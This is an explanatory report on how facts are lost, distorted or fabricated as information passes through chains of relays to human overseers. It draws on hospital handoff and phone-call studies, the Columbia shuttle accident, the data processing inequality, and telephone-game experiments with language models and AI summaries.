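# Information chains in human oversight: how relayed and summarised information affects overseers' decisions

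## What an information chain is and why overseers depend on one

An information chain is the sequence of people, records and systems that carry facts about an event to the person who has to decide how to respond. Hospitals depend on such chains, and people who supervise AI systems increasingly do too.

An elderly woman on a medical ward becomes confused at two in the morning. Her chart shows that her sodium level that evening was 118 millimoles per litre, well below the normal minimum of about 135. Sodium that low can cause confusion by itself and needs prompt treatment. The nurse, who has eleven other patients, writes in the night log that the woman is newly confused. A program condenses the log into a short summary for the doctor on call, who is at home, and the summary mentions the confusion. The doctor assumes the woman is disoriented by her unfamiliar surroundings and asks the nurse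 to leave a light on and check on her every hour. Everything the doctor was told was true, but it didn't include the sodium result, which stays in the chart until the morning round.

The *source* is the event itself or the fullest record of it, here the patient and her chart. A *relay* is a person or system that receives an account and passes on its own version. The nurse and the summarising program are both relays, and the log entry and the summary are the *accounts* they pass on. The doctor is the *overseer*, the person responsible for judging a situation and approving, correcting or stopping what others do about it. The *decision* is the order to leave a light on. One person can hold several of these roles. The doctor also becomes a relay when handing the patient over to the day team at seven in the morning.

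The case is plausible. *Errors in after-hours phone consultations* describes a simulation that Joffe, Turley and colleagues ran in Houston in 2010 and 2011, which included a very similar patient, confused and with a sodium of 119. Nurses read charts based on real patients' records, then phoned a doctor for instructions. The doctor heard the finding that explained the problem, such as the low sodium, in only 31 of 93 calls.

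### Omission, distortion, fabrication

The missing sodium result is an *omission*, meaning a fact that is in the source and matters to the decision but is missing from the account. The chart also records what the woman ate for supper, but a good account for the doctor leaves that out because it doesn't matter to the decision. Nobody can judge whether an account is complete without knowing which decision it has to serve. A summary without the sodium result might be adequate for the person who arranges her transport home.

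A *distortion* is a fact that a relay passes on with its meaning, degree or certainty changed. If the nurse had written "sodium a bit low", the doctor would have known that the sodium was low but underestimated how low. A *fabrication* is a statement that nothing in the source supports. If the summary had included "known dementia" when no note in the chart mentions dementia, the doctor would have had a ready explanation for the confusion and even less reason to ask about blood tests. A fabrication produced by an AI model is usually called a *hallucination*.

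A reader cannot always tell from the wording of an account which kind of error it contains. In five of the Houston calls, the nurse gave incorrect information about the key finding, for instance reporting a normal sodium level when it was low. That is a distortion, because the chart held a real value and the nurse changed it. If the laboratory had never measured the sodium, the same sentence would be a fabrication. A reader can tell the two apart only by checking the source. Omissions are even harder to notice, because they leave no statement for a doubtful reader to question.

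Researchers who grade medical summaries use much the same division. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, 22 senior physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, checked summaries of 100 hospital stays, written to tell the next doctor what happened in hospital, for inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations. They did not know whether a physician or an AI model had written each summary. TechTarget reported that in a later pilot at Stanford, physicians gave safety feedback on 100 AI-written summaries and flagged omissions in 25% of them and hallucinations in 2%.

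### Forwarding, selecting, interpreting

What can go wrong depends on what the relay does with the record. A relay *forwards* a record when it passes on all of it, as when a laboratory system sends the full set of blood results to a doctor's phone. The results may arrive late, or the doctor may never open them, but nobody has selected which results to send.

A relay that *selects* passes on only some of the facts, unchanged, as when a nurse reads out three results from a list of twenty. The obvious risk is omitting something important, but selection can also make the facts that remain misleading. A doctor who hears "sodium 118" without hearing that it was 119 a month ago could take it for a sudden emergency.

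A relay that *interprets* passes on a conclusion drawn from the facts, such as "disoriented, probably the new surroundings". Any of the three errors can occur, and the overseer has trouble correcting them because the conclusion arrives without the observations behind it. But interpretation is also much of what makes a relay useful. An experienced nurse's judgement that a patient is getting worse may help the doctor more than a page of vital signs.

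People on the phone tend to do all of this at once, but a summarising system can separate the steps. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for patients admitted to hospital with heart failure. A language model, a program that has learned to generate text from very large amounts of it, first searches earlier notes for items on a list drawn up by medical experts. One item is the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out at each beat. The model then writes up the items it found as readable prose, points out trends and contradictions, and adds references to the original notes.

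A fact could drop out of this system at two points. The system reads recent discharge summaries, notes from the patient's regular doctor and notes from heart clinics, so it misses any finding recorded only elsewhere. A finding that the list does not ask for will probably be lost at the extraction step. The model cannot include anything lost at either point when it writes the prose.

### Why overseers do not read the source

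The plainest reason overseers depend on information chains is that they lack the time to read everything themselves. Verma and colleagues point out that a single patient's electronic record can hold hundreds or even thousands of notes. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* cites estimates that outpatient clinicians spend close to 80 minutes a day reviewing charts before appointments. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read and absorb one simulated primary care record. At that pace, a doctor covering thirty patients would need about three and a half hours to read every record once. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, summarised a record in a median of 16 seconds, and clinicians rated its summaries only slightly below those written by colleagues (7.00 against 7.39).

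Writing accounts also takes time, so hospitals want to hand over that task too. According to Stanford University (2026), writing one discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes, and its researchers found that use of their AI tool was associated with lower burnout scores among the clinicians.

Some overseers could not read the source even if they had time. A doctor on call, for example, may be outside the hospital with only a telephone, and so relies on the ward nurse to relay what is in the chart. Joffe and colleagues describe doctors who have never met the patient, or who know only what a colleague told them at the end of the day, such as "40-year-old with pneumonia, doing well".

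The last reason overseers depend on an information chain is that they may lack the expertise to understand a record even when they have access to it. A hospital's safety officer, for example, may be able to judge whether a diagnostic program is harming patients but unable to understand its technical logs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, expect overseers of AI to need increasing technical knowledge of how models behave and fail, as well as knowledge of the field in which the model is used. Few people have both, so specialists have to explain information from their own area to one another.

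A good summary can easily leave an overseer better placed than a complete record that nobody has opened, so even an ideal overseer would not do without every relay. The doctor in the invented case had no realistic prospect of reading the whole chart at two in the morning, and without the nurse's note would not have known about the confusion either.

There is little direct evidence for that last claim. Verma and colleagues had eight physicians answer 19 questions about each of eight patients, sometimes from the chart alone and sometimes with an AI-written summary as well. Accuracy was about the same, at 88.1% with the chart alone and 86.7% with the summary added. The average time fell from 10.3 to 9.45 minutes, a difference that could be chance. When they had a summary, the physicians used only the summary for 69.5% of the questions, and were about as accurate on those as when working from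 the chart. That is mildly reassuring, though eight physicians are too few to rule out a small loss of accuracy, and they chose when to trust the summary. They also always had the chart and time to search it. A doctor on call often has neither, and may have no information at all without a summary.

### AI agents and the people who oversee them

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps with limited human supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an example from 2025, when the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude's job was to choose the stock, set the prices and make a profit. By the end of the month the business had lost money. The agent had repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and given steep discounts to employees who asked for them.

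An owner who looked only at the month's balance would have learned of the loss but not about the cubes. To find out about the cubes, someone has to read the *transcript*, the log of an agent's run, which contains its instructions, stated reasoning, actions and the results of those actions. A transcript does for an agent roughly what a chart does for a patient, and it has the same drawback, since a long run can produce far more text than anyone will read. A common remedy is an AI-written summary, a short account of the record generated by a language model. Because the model writes new sentences instead of only copying old ones, it interprets as well as selects, and it can introduce statements that the record does not support.

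Gaube and colleagues use a working definition of human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law requires it. The definition came out of discussions among researchers from several disciplines and is a proposal about how to organise the work, so it doesn't show how well oversight works in practice.

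In one hospital example, a program looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects individual reports, a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in performance across many patients, and a committee can restrict the program's use. The safety officer sees trends on a dashboard, and the committee sees what the safety officer brings to it. This kind of oversight contains an information chain, and the people with the widest powers tend to be furthest from the scans.

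Gaube and colleagues argue that monitoring succeeds only if the relevant signs are available to the overseer, and the overseer notices them and reads them correctly. Monitoring gets worse when signs are hidden, late or scattered across several systems. In the case of the confused patient, the first condition failed. The doctor had the authority to order treatment and presumably knew what low sodium does to the brain, but the relays between the chart and the doctor did not pass on the sodium result.

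### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces. Overseers must be able to remain aware of it, particularly where a system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions.

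These duties cover how companies build and supply a system. They assume that the overseer sees the system's behaviour, and Article 14 has no separate rule for accounts of that behaviour that other people or programs prepare for the overseer. An overseer could have a working stop button but rely on a summary that omits the reason to press it.

The duty does not apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it from August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The earlier date covers uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and the later one covers AI in medical devices, according to the law firm briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (White & Case, 2026). The duty may not cover many agents. Gardhouse and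 colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. They also consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

Anyone who oversees from the far end of an information chain, with or without a legal duty, is in much the same position as the doctor on call. What information has been lost by the time the account reaches the overseer? How does the overseer use what remains? How can the loss be detected before someone acts on the account?

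## How loss accumulates with each step

The doctor on call in the invented case was two relays away from the chart, but many chains are longer. For example, a consultant on the morning round may hear the day doctor's account of what the night doctor heard from the nurse.

### What a relay cannot add

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, puts a ceiling on what such a chain can deliver. Let X be the source, Y the account that a relay makes of it, and Z the account that a second relay makes after seeing only Y. The *data processing inequality* is then

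I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Here I(X;Y) is the *mutual information* between X and Y, the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In words, no relay can add information about the source that it did not receive.

The proof takes a few lines. There are two ways to break up the information that Y and Z together carry about X, and they must give the same total:

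I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The vertical bar means "given". I(X;Z|Y) is what Z would add about the source for someone who already has Y, and it is zero because the second relay made Z from Y alone. The last term, I(X;Y|Z), cannot be negative, so I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Z). They are equal only if someone holding Z would learn nothing more about the source from Y, as when the second relay forwards everything.

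Suppose a chain of relays passes on whether a patient's sodium is low, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and each relay reverses the answer it receives one time in ten. The first account carries 0.53 bits of the original one bit of information, the second carries 0.32, and the fifth only 0.08. The fifth account is still right about two times in three, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

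The inequality applies only if the second relay has no other route to the source. A night doctor who walks to the ward and opens the chart has another route, and can recover what the nurse omitted. Expertise does not replace this access. A doctor who hears that a confused patient takes diuretics may well suspect low sodium, since those drugs often cause it, but that suspicion rests on what the nurse passed on and general knowledge about patients. Only the blood result can show whether this patient's sodium is low.

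The theorem is also seriously limited as a guide to oversight, because mutual information measures what an ideal reader, with unlimited time and skill, could extract from an account. By that measure, a summary can never beat the full chart. But the doctor on call had no chance to open the chart, and so was not an ideal reader. The measure also doesn't reflect which facts matter to the decision. The inequality therefore means that later steps in the chain cannot repair a loss, but a good summary may still improve a hurried person's decision.

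### The chance that a fact survives

In a simple model, each relay keeps a fact with probability p, independently of the others, so the fact survives n steps with probability pⁿ. Five relays that each keep 90% of the important facts would deliver about 59% of them (0.9⁵). To deliver 90% after five steps, each relay would have to keep about 98%.

Real steps are not independent, so the loss can be larger or smaller than it would be if they were. Suppose half the facts in an account are so striking that every relay repeats them, while the other half survive each step with probability 0.8. On average, 90% of the facts again survive the first step, but after five steps 66% remain instead of 59%, because many of the fragile facts are lost early and most of those left are the striking ones. However, if the decisive fact is a fragile one, its chance of surviving all five steps is only 0.8⁵, or about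 one in three.

Steps in a relay also share causes of error. If five nurses in turn fill in the same form, with no space for blood results, the sodium value is lost at the first step and the other four don't affect it. The wording at one step also affects the next, because "sodium 118" is easy to copy, while "bloods a bit off" gives the next person almost nothing to pass on.

### Retelling and shortening

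People usually shorten a long account as they pass it on, so it is hard to tell whether the relaying or the shortening causes the loss. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) describes an experiment designed to separate the two. It used 16 abstracts, each about 2,000 characters long, from *New England Journal of Medicine* papers on vaccination, breast cancer, heart disease and nutrition. A paid online worker cut an abstract to about 1,000 characters, another worker cut the result to 500, and others continued through 250 and 125 down to 64, roughly the length of a headline. Each abstract went through eight of these chains.

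For comparison, other workers cut the original abstract directly to each of the five lengths, again eight times per length. A 64-character summary at the end of a chain and a 64-character control are equally short, but the writer of the control worked from the whole abstract, so anything missing from the control was lost through shortening. Any further loss in the chain comes from retelling, which the researchers call the telephone effect. They told all the workers to convey the most important information, as if informing another person, and disabled copying and pasting.

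To measure the losses, the researchers wrote out each abstract's main facts as short statements about the participants, the intervention, the outcomes and the conclusion. Three workers then judged whether a summary captured each fact fully, captured only its essence, missed it or contradicted it. The researchers reviewed the results by hand because the three workers did not all agree in a third of cases.

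One of the abstracts reported a large study of coffee drinking and death rates. Coffee drinkers had died at a higher rate, but they also smoked more, and the association reversed once the analysis adjusted for smoking and other differences. In one chain, the reversal became less clear with each cut, and the last summary contradicted the study's conclusion.

The chains did worse than the controls overall, and they did worst on conclusions. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues put the gap on conclusions at about 25 percentage points between summaries of the same length, though in their detailed results they report the gap in *fully* captured conclusions only as greater than 15 points. At 64 characters, facts about who took part made up 29% of the fully preserved facts in the chains and 14% in the controls, while conclusions made up 4% in the chains and 13% in the controls.

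A likely reason is that a conclusion ties several facts together, and a reader can work out how they fit from the whole abstract but not from a previous worker's sentence alone. In line with this, even when a summary included a conclusion, the next worker in the chain was less likely to keep it than a worker who had the original.

The step-by-step survival rates in real chains also depart from the pⁿ model. The researchers tracked key phrases such as "mortality" separately from whole facts. As the chain went on, a phrase's chance of surviving the next step rose, much as it would if some phrases were hard to lose, while a fact's chance fell. A summary can therefore still contain the right words after it has stopped conveying what they meant, and a check that only looks for key terms would miss this.

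Retelling did not always make summaries worse. Those written from the best summary at the previous step preserved most kinds of fact at least as well as the controls did. A clear 500-character text by another layperson may be easier to condense correctly than 2,000 characters of medical prose. This is the best experimental support for the idea that a good relay can help the next reader. But the benefit did not extend to the conclusions or to the general description of the intervention, and the researchers identified the best summaries afterwards by comparing them with the original, which a person in the middle of a real chain cannot do.

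Among workers who had the original abstract, those who scored well on a quiz about the topic lost significantly fewer facts than those who scored badly, but among workers in the chains the difference was not significant. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, since a knowledgeable reader at the end of a chain can't restore a fact that an earlier relay dropped. It suggests that an organisation with one expert and several generalists should put the expert first in the chain.

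The last comparison was between extracts, which keep the original wording, and paraphrases. The researchers matched summaries that contained about the same number of facts but differed in how many of the original key phrases they kept. This difference mattered little in the early steps, but in later steps the summaries closer to the original wording lost less. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between chains and controls, because the workers chose how to write their summaries and counting key phrases is a rough way to tell an extract from a paraphrase.

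### Five handoffs in a row

The workers in that experiment had the text in front of them and had to shorten it. Clinicians giving a handoff, the transfer of information and responsibility for a patient, have no character limit but may have to work from memory.

Pothier and colleagues tested this in 2005 by passing the details of 12 fictional patients through five consecutive simulated handoffs between nurses. *Handoffs* (2008), a chapter in a US government handbook for nurses, gives their results. When the nurses only spoke, between 0% and 26% of the details survived, depending on the point in the chain. When the receiving nurse took notes, 31% to 58% survived, and when a printed sheet with the patients' details accompanied the conversation, 96% to 100% did. No details survived in two of the five spoken handoffs, presumably the last two, since nurses could not recover the details once all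 of them were lost. Incorrect details also appeared when the nurses relied on speech alone, but not when they had the printed sheet.

The figures for note-taking fit the pⁿ model badly. If 58% of the details remained after the first handoff and 31% after the fifth, the first step lost 42% of the details and each later step lost only about 14% of what was left. A constant survival rate of 58% would have left about 7% after the fifth. Plausibly, a nurse who writes while listening misses a good deal, but a short written list is then fairly easy to read out and copy.

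Bhabra, Mackeith, Pothier and colleagues repeated the exercise with doctors in *An experimental comparison of handover methods* (2007). After five handoffs, 2.5% of the information remained with speech alone, 85.5% with notes and 99% with a printed sheet. The two experiments had similar results for speech and the printed sheet but very different results for notes, probably because a lot depends on who takes the notes and how.

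Both were small simulations. No patient's condition changed during the exercise, and real clinicians can also look at the patient. The scoring also counted every detail equally, so it couldn't distinguish a nurse who forgot everything from one who remembered only the two details that mattered. But the difference between methods is striking enough to be informative despite these limits. With a printed sheet, the fifth nurse reads the same document as the first, so the information doesn't pass through a chain of retellings. Like any forwarded record, though, the sheet carries forward its original omissions. If the person who prepared it left out the sodium result, it will be missing from all five nurses' handovers.

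### Chains of language models

AI systems increasingly work from text that other AI systems have produced. Several agents may report to a coordinating agent, which then reports to a person. Language models don't forget a page between reading it and writing about it, as a nurse might, so in principle they could pass on information as completely as a printed sheet does. Experiments since 2024 suggest that whether they do depends heavily on their instructions.

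Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 50-step chains with six models that are now well out of date. In each chain, every copy of a model received the previous copy's text with an instruction to rephrase it without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were at each step.

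They were looking for *attractors*, states that texts drift towards wherever they start. To find them, they fitted a straight line, final = a + s × initial, which predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start. If the size of s is below 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed value, a/(1 − s). The closer s is to zero, the stronger the pull towards that value, and at s = 0 the end of the chain would carry no information about the start.

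All the combinations Perez and colleagues tried had such a fixed value, and the pull towards it was strongest where the instructions were loosest. In many cases the texts after 50 steps also differed from those after one step in ways that nobody could have predicted from the first step alone. The pⁿ model doesn't account for this because it treats loss as random, whereas these texts drifted in particular directions. For instance, toxicity fell quickly towards zero. Warnings might fade in the same way, so that an alarming report becomes bland after enough rewriting. The experiment can't settle that, because toxicity here meant rude or disrespectful language, and the researchers did not check whether facts survived.

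In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English news articles, book summaries and film scripts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, 100 times. After each round, another model broke the English version into individual claims and compared each one with the original. This method detects distortions and fabrications but misses nearly all omissions, since a text that had shrunk to a single accurate sentence would get full marks.

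In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a small model by current standards, repeatedly translated the story through Thai. After two rounds the story was nearly intact. By the tenth, a bus had been fined $50,000 because of a large rock. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. The figure of 50,000 survived after its original context was lost, much as key phrases did in the human chains.

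The amount of factual loss varied widely. On the news articles, Llama's average rate of loss was more than four times as high through Thai as through French. In the most complicated arrangement, where two models took turns and each round passed through four other languages, only about 5% of the claims still had support in the original after ten rounds.

Two simple changes helped preserve details. One was instructing the model not to add, omit or modify any details, rather than only asking it to translate. The other was lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. With the temperature almost at zero, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds of translation through French and then stayed level. That makes sense, because once a model without randomness returns a text unchanged, it will keep doing so. This result suggests that distortion can stop after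 a small initial loss, although Mohamed and colleagues call it unavoidable.

These results may not apply to oversight, because incident reports aren't translated into Thai a hundred times. But texts also lost accuracy, though more steadily, when models repeatedly rephrased 30 news articles after being told to preserve the full meaning. Chains that mixed three different models lost the most. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, however, and a much stronger model might make far fewer errors per step. Errors would also have much less chance to build up in a chain of three or four steps.

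How fast a message drifts can depend on the instructions given to those relaying it. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), mainly a critique of research that uses language models to simulate human societies, reports a repeat of a 2025 telephone game in which 15 agents passed on a message in their own words. Messages survived quite well in the 2025 experiment, but the agents were told to transmit them "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster.

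They also report that agents without the instruction did not differ significantly from agents told to be as inaccurate as possible. This is weak evidence that the two groups performed alike, because the estimated difference between them was about four times the size of the one that did reach significance, but much noisier. The measure is also limited because it compares the general meaning of two texts as a single number, so a message that loses the word "not" can still get a high score.

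Even so, the main finding matters for anyone who builds a chain of agents. An agent told to write a brief update for its coordinator has not been explicitly told to be accurate, and its designer may never have thought to add that instruction. The three experiments measured either the general character of a text or the accuracy of much weaker models, so it would be worth testing this directly with current models, by planting a decisive fact in a long record and counting how often it reaches the end of a chain of three or four reports.

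### The foam strike on Columbia

In a chain inside an organisation, the people at the top can also turn down requests for more information. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia shortly after launch and struck the left wing. It made a hole that let in hot gas when the shuttle returned on 1 February. All seven astronauts died. In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced how the engineers' concern about the strike had reached the mission managers.

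The engineers assessing the strike did not know exactly where the foam had hit or what damage it had done, so they wanted pictures of the wing in orbit. They sent their request up through the engineering department instead of the channel for running the mission. Managers took it as something the engineers would like to have rather than something the flight needed, and did not pursue it. This was a distortion of degree, like "sodium a bit low". It also left the engineers without the pictures, which would have given them new information from the source.

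Without pictures, the engineers had to estimate the damage with a computer model based largely on tests with pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. They presented their analysis on 24 January. The heading of one slide suggested that the test data erred on the side of caution, and the slide mentioned only near the bottom that the actual strike was far outside the range of those tests. The board commented that explanations and supporting details tend to drop out as an analysis moves up a hierarchy, and that a senior manager could have read this slide without realising that lives were at stake.

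The manager who had heard the presentation then summarised it aloud for the team in charge of the mission. He said that there could be significant damage to the heat-resistant tiles but that the analysis did not show the heat burning through, and that the size of the debris and where it had struck were very uncertain. The chair of the meeting restated this as no catastrophic damage and perhaps some tiles to replace, and the manager agreed. Every earlier account had included the uncertainty. The board judged that the managers concentrated on the answer and paid too little attention to the doubts that undermined it.

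## What is lost when nurses and doctors report to one another

NASA's managers had sixteen days and several teams of engineers, whereas a doctor on call at night may give an order within minutes, after a single conversation with a nurse. Short chains like this are easier to study, because researchers can record what the nurse tells the doctor and compare it with the chart.

### One call, step by step

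One of the six cases in the Houston simulation by Joffe and colleagues shows at how many points a fact can be lost. The patient's chart contains orders for insulin, which lowers blood sugar, and glucose, which raises it, although the patient's blood sugar is normal. Together the orders make sense as a treatment for high potassium, which can stop the heart. Insulin moves potassium out of the blood, and glucose keeps blood sugar from falling too far. One possible cause of high potassium is tacrolimus, a drug that transplant patients take.

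The nurse has to find all this in a folder of admission and progress notes, orders, medication lists, nursing notes, test results and a bedside chart, then choose what to mention. The odd insulin order is the obvious reason to phone, and a nurse who starts from it will probably have the latest blood sugar reading ready.

The doctor is at home, has never seen the patient and has no chart. A doctor who is asked about insulin will tend to ask for the blood sugar and decide on a dose. If the nurse mentions the potassium, the doctor can treat it, but still has to ask why it is high. A doctor who doesn't learn about the tacrolimus may bring the potassium down for the night without addressing the cause.

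### What reached the doctors in Houston

The researchers recruited 22 pairs, each a ward nurse and a doctor who regularly took such calls, and analysed 108 calls by 20 of the pairs. The cases covered the six most common reasons for phoning at night: fever, blood sugar, behaviour, medication, blood pressure and pain. Each nurse had up to two hours to read six charts in a quiet room. The nurses and doctors knew the study was about communication but not what the researchers were counting.

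The researchers had identified one or two key facts in each chart. A *situation cue* is what is wrong with the patient, such as sudden confusion. A *background cue* is the specific finding that explains why the patient has it, such as a very low sodium level. The totals below differ because one case had no usable situation cue and another had no usable background cue.

| | Situation cue (what is wrong) | Background cue (why) |
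|---|---|---|
| Calls that should have included the cue | 88 | 93 |
| Nurse reported it without a question | 76 | 26 |
| Doctor obtained it by asking | 3 | 5 |
| Total that reached the doctor | 79 (90%) | 31 (33%) |
| Doctor acted on it | 45 | 15 |

So the doctors nearly always learned what was wrong but usually not why. In the 67 calls where the nurse had not given the background cue, the doctor asked a question that could have brought it out only 8 times. The nurses answered five of those eight questions correctly, which suggests that they could often supply the fact when asked.

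In 5 of the 12 calls in which the nurse did not report the situation cue, she reported something misleading instead, such as a new fever when the patient's fever had persisted. This distortion matters because a persistent fever raises different questions from a new one. False reports of the background cue, such as the normal sodium level, were rarer, at 5 of 67.

Doctors often did not act on the facts they received. They acted on 15 of the 31 background cues they heard, even though the researchers counted a single suitable order as acting. For low sodium, repeating the blood test was enough. Across all the calls, the explanation for the patient's problem both reached the doctor and led to a suitable order about one time in six. In 41% of the calls about confusion and 70% of those about high potassium, doctors treated the immediate problem without looking for a cause.

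Hearing the background cue may have helped doctors recognise the situation. They responded properly to the situation in 18 of the 25 calls (72%) in which they heard both cues, compared with 57% of all calls in which they heard the situation cue. But the difference could easily be due to chance.

One case tested the effect of passing on a true but unimportant detail. The chart of a patient with a persistent fever after surgery mentioned two or three loose stools, which hinted at an infection with *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea in hospital patients. Nothing else in the chart supported that diagnosis. Of the doctors who took this call, 78% considered *C. difficile* and only 31% considered any other infection caught in hospital. Checking the account against the chart would have revealed no error, but the minor detail had drawn the doctors' attention away from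 likelier explanations.

In the chest pain case, only 54% of doctors considered a blood clot in the lung, although the description strongly suggested one. Joffe and colleagues suspect that the patient's history of heart failure seemed to explain the symptoms. Of the eight doctors who did consider a clot, four ordered a chest scan, and only two noticed that the patient had kidney disease and chose a suitable type of scan. Background facts can therefore affect both the diagnosis and the choice of test.

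Doctors who asked more about the patient's background responded better to the situation. Asking may have helped, but a doctor who already suspects the right cause will also ask more questions, so the direction of the effect isn't clear.

Some of the study's limits could have made the results worse than in real calls, and others could have made them better. The nurses could not see a patient, and real doctors sometimes know something about the person they are treating. But nobody interrupted the nurses, the doctors were not short of sleep, and the scoring was lenient. A single reviewer, who knew the study's purpose, scored all the calls, and the researchers had picked cases of moderate difficulty. For these reasons they did not try to estimate how often real calls harm patients. Still, these weaknesses are unlikely to fully explain the wide gap between 90% and 33%.

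### A form that listed the missing facts

One possible remedy is to give the nurse a form with a space for the background finding. Joffe, Turley and colleagues (2013) tested such forms, apparently in the same sessions, in *Evaluation of a problem-specific SBAR tool to improve after-hours nurse-physician phone communication*. SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation, a widely used order for presenting a patient. The researchers wrote a separate form for each type of problem. The form for a confused patient, for example, directed the nurse to findings such as the sodium level. Each nurse handled three cases with the forms and three without.

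The forms did not help. In the 92 calls in this analysis, nurses reported the situation cue about equally often with a form (88%) and without one (84%). They reported the background cue in 14% of calls with a form and 31% without. That difference could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that the forms did harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely. The later analysis of 108 calls also found no sign that doctors acted more appropriately when the nurse had used a form.

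The forms listed what to include, so this finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that nurses leave things out because nobody has told them what to report. A nurse may have filled in the form and then talked about what seemed urgent, or not found the result, or found it and not seen its importance. The published figures cover only what nurses told the doctor, so they can't show which of these happened.

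### Handoffs between doctors

The Houston nurses were speaking to people from another profession about patients they had only read about. Doctors also leave out a great deal at handover, even though they are describing their own patients to other doctors.

In *ED handoffs*, Maughan, Lei and Cydulka (2011) had two trained medical students watch emergency doctors in Cleveland hand over 992 patients at the end of their shifts. The doctors thought the students were studying workflow. After each handoff, the students compared what the outgoing doctor had told the next one with the typed notes and laboratory results in the patient's record. They counted only clinically important findings, and counted a laboratory result as omitted only if it had been available for more than half an hour.

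Omission was the main problem here too. Doctors left out at least one important examination finding in 45% of handoffs and at least one important laboratory result in 29%. Statements that contradicted the record were less common, at 13% for examination findings and 4% for laboratory results.

Doctors gave a diagnosis in 90% of handoffs and discussed where the patient would go next in 86%, but they reported any examination findings in only 41%. For 7% of patients, they said only that the person would soon be leaving. Handoffs averaged 1.4 minutes per patient. A diagnosis sums up a case quickly, but the next doctor often received it without the observations that supported it.

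Doctors omitted about seven times as many laboratory results for patients who had been in the department for more than six hours as for those who had been there for less than two. This must be partly because more results had come back for the longer-staying patients, so there were more to leave out. Maughan and colleagues suggest that doctors also settle on a small set of facts about a patient and keep repeating them while omitting earlier findings.

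Handoffs omitted 35% fewer examination findings when the receiving doctor took notes, and 28% fewer when the doctor typed notes or looked at the electronic record during the handoff. Perhaps a doctor who is looking at the record notices what has not come up and asks about it. The study was observational, so it can't rule out that careful doctors are more likely both to take notes and to ask good questions.

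The omissions in Cleveland may not have been harmful, since the next doctor could look in the record, but the researchers did not track what happened to the patients. Serious findings also go missing. Relias Media's *Patient care endangered by less than smooth handoffs* reports a Yale-led study in which staff failed to mention low blood pressure or low oxygen in nearly one in seven emergency handoffs.

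AHRQ PSNet's *Triple handoff*, a case on a US government patient safety site, describes a delay in treatment that the commentary attributes to information lost in handoffs. Staff took a chest x-ray at six in the evening. A radiologist read it the next morning and saw a large pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. At half past two that afternoon, the patient got a chest tube to let the air out. The patient recovered without lasting harm.

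Nurses' end-of-shift reports to each other show similar gaps. *Handoffs* cites a study that compared such reports with the patients' actual condition and found that 12% of the information was missing. In another study it cites, 67% of the written sheets that doctors left for one another contained errors such as a missing allergy or an incorrect drug.

### Thirty doctors with the same patients

Doctors are hard to compare on a real ward because no two hand over the same patients. In *A Simulation Study on Handoffs and Cross-coverage*, Blondon (2017) had 30 hospital doctors in Geneva work through a simulated Friday evening with the same patients. Each doctor first received a scripted handoff of four patients. The doctor then worked alone with the electronic records and took four phone calls from a nurse, two of them about patients who had not been part of the handoff. Finally, the doctor had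 to leave unexpectedly and hand over all six patients to a colleague.

In a single session, the doctor received a handoff, read the record and gave a final handoff. A mistake in the final one could come from the first handoff, from the way the doctor read the record or from the doctor's own reasoning during the shift. Blondon's analysis found 42 errors in the final handoffs. Omissions again outnumbered incorrect data, by 28 to 14.

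Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, reanalysed the same sessions against a stricter standard. For each patient, three senior doctors agreed on a list of what a good handoff would contain. Participants passed on 52% of it on average, ranging from 16% for the worst to 68% for the best. About 63% of what they did pass on was not on the senior doctors' list, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

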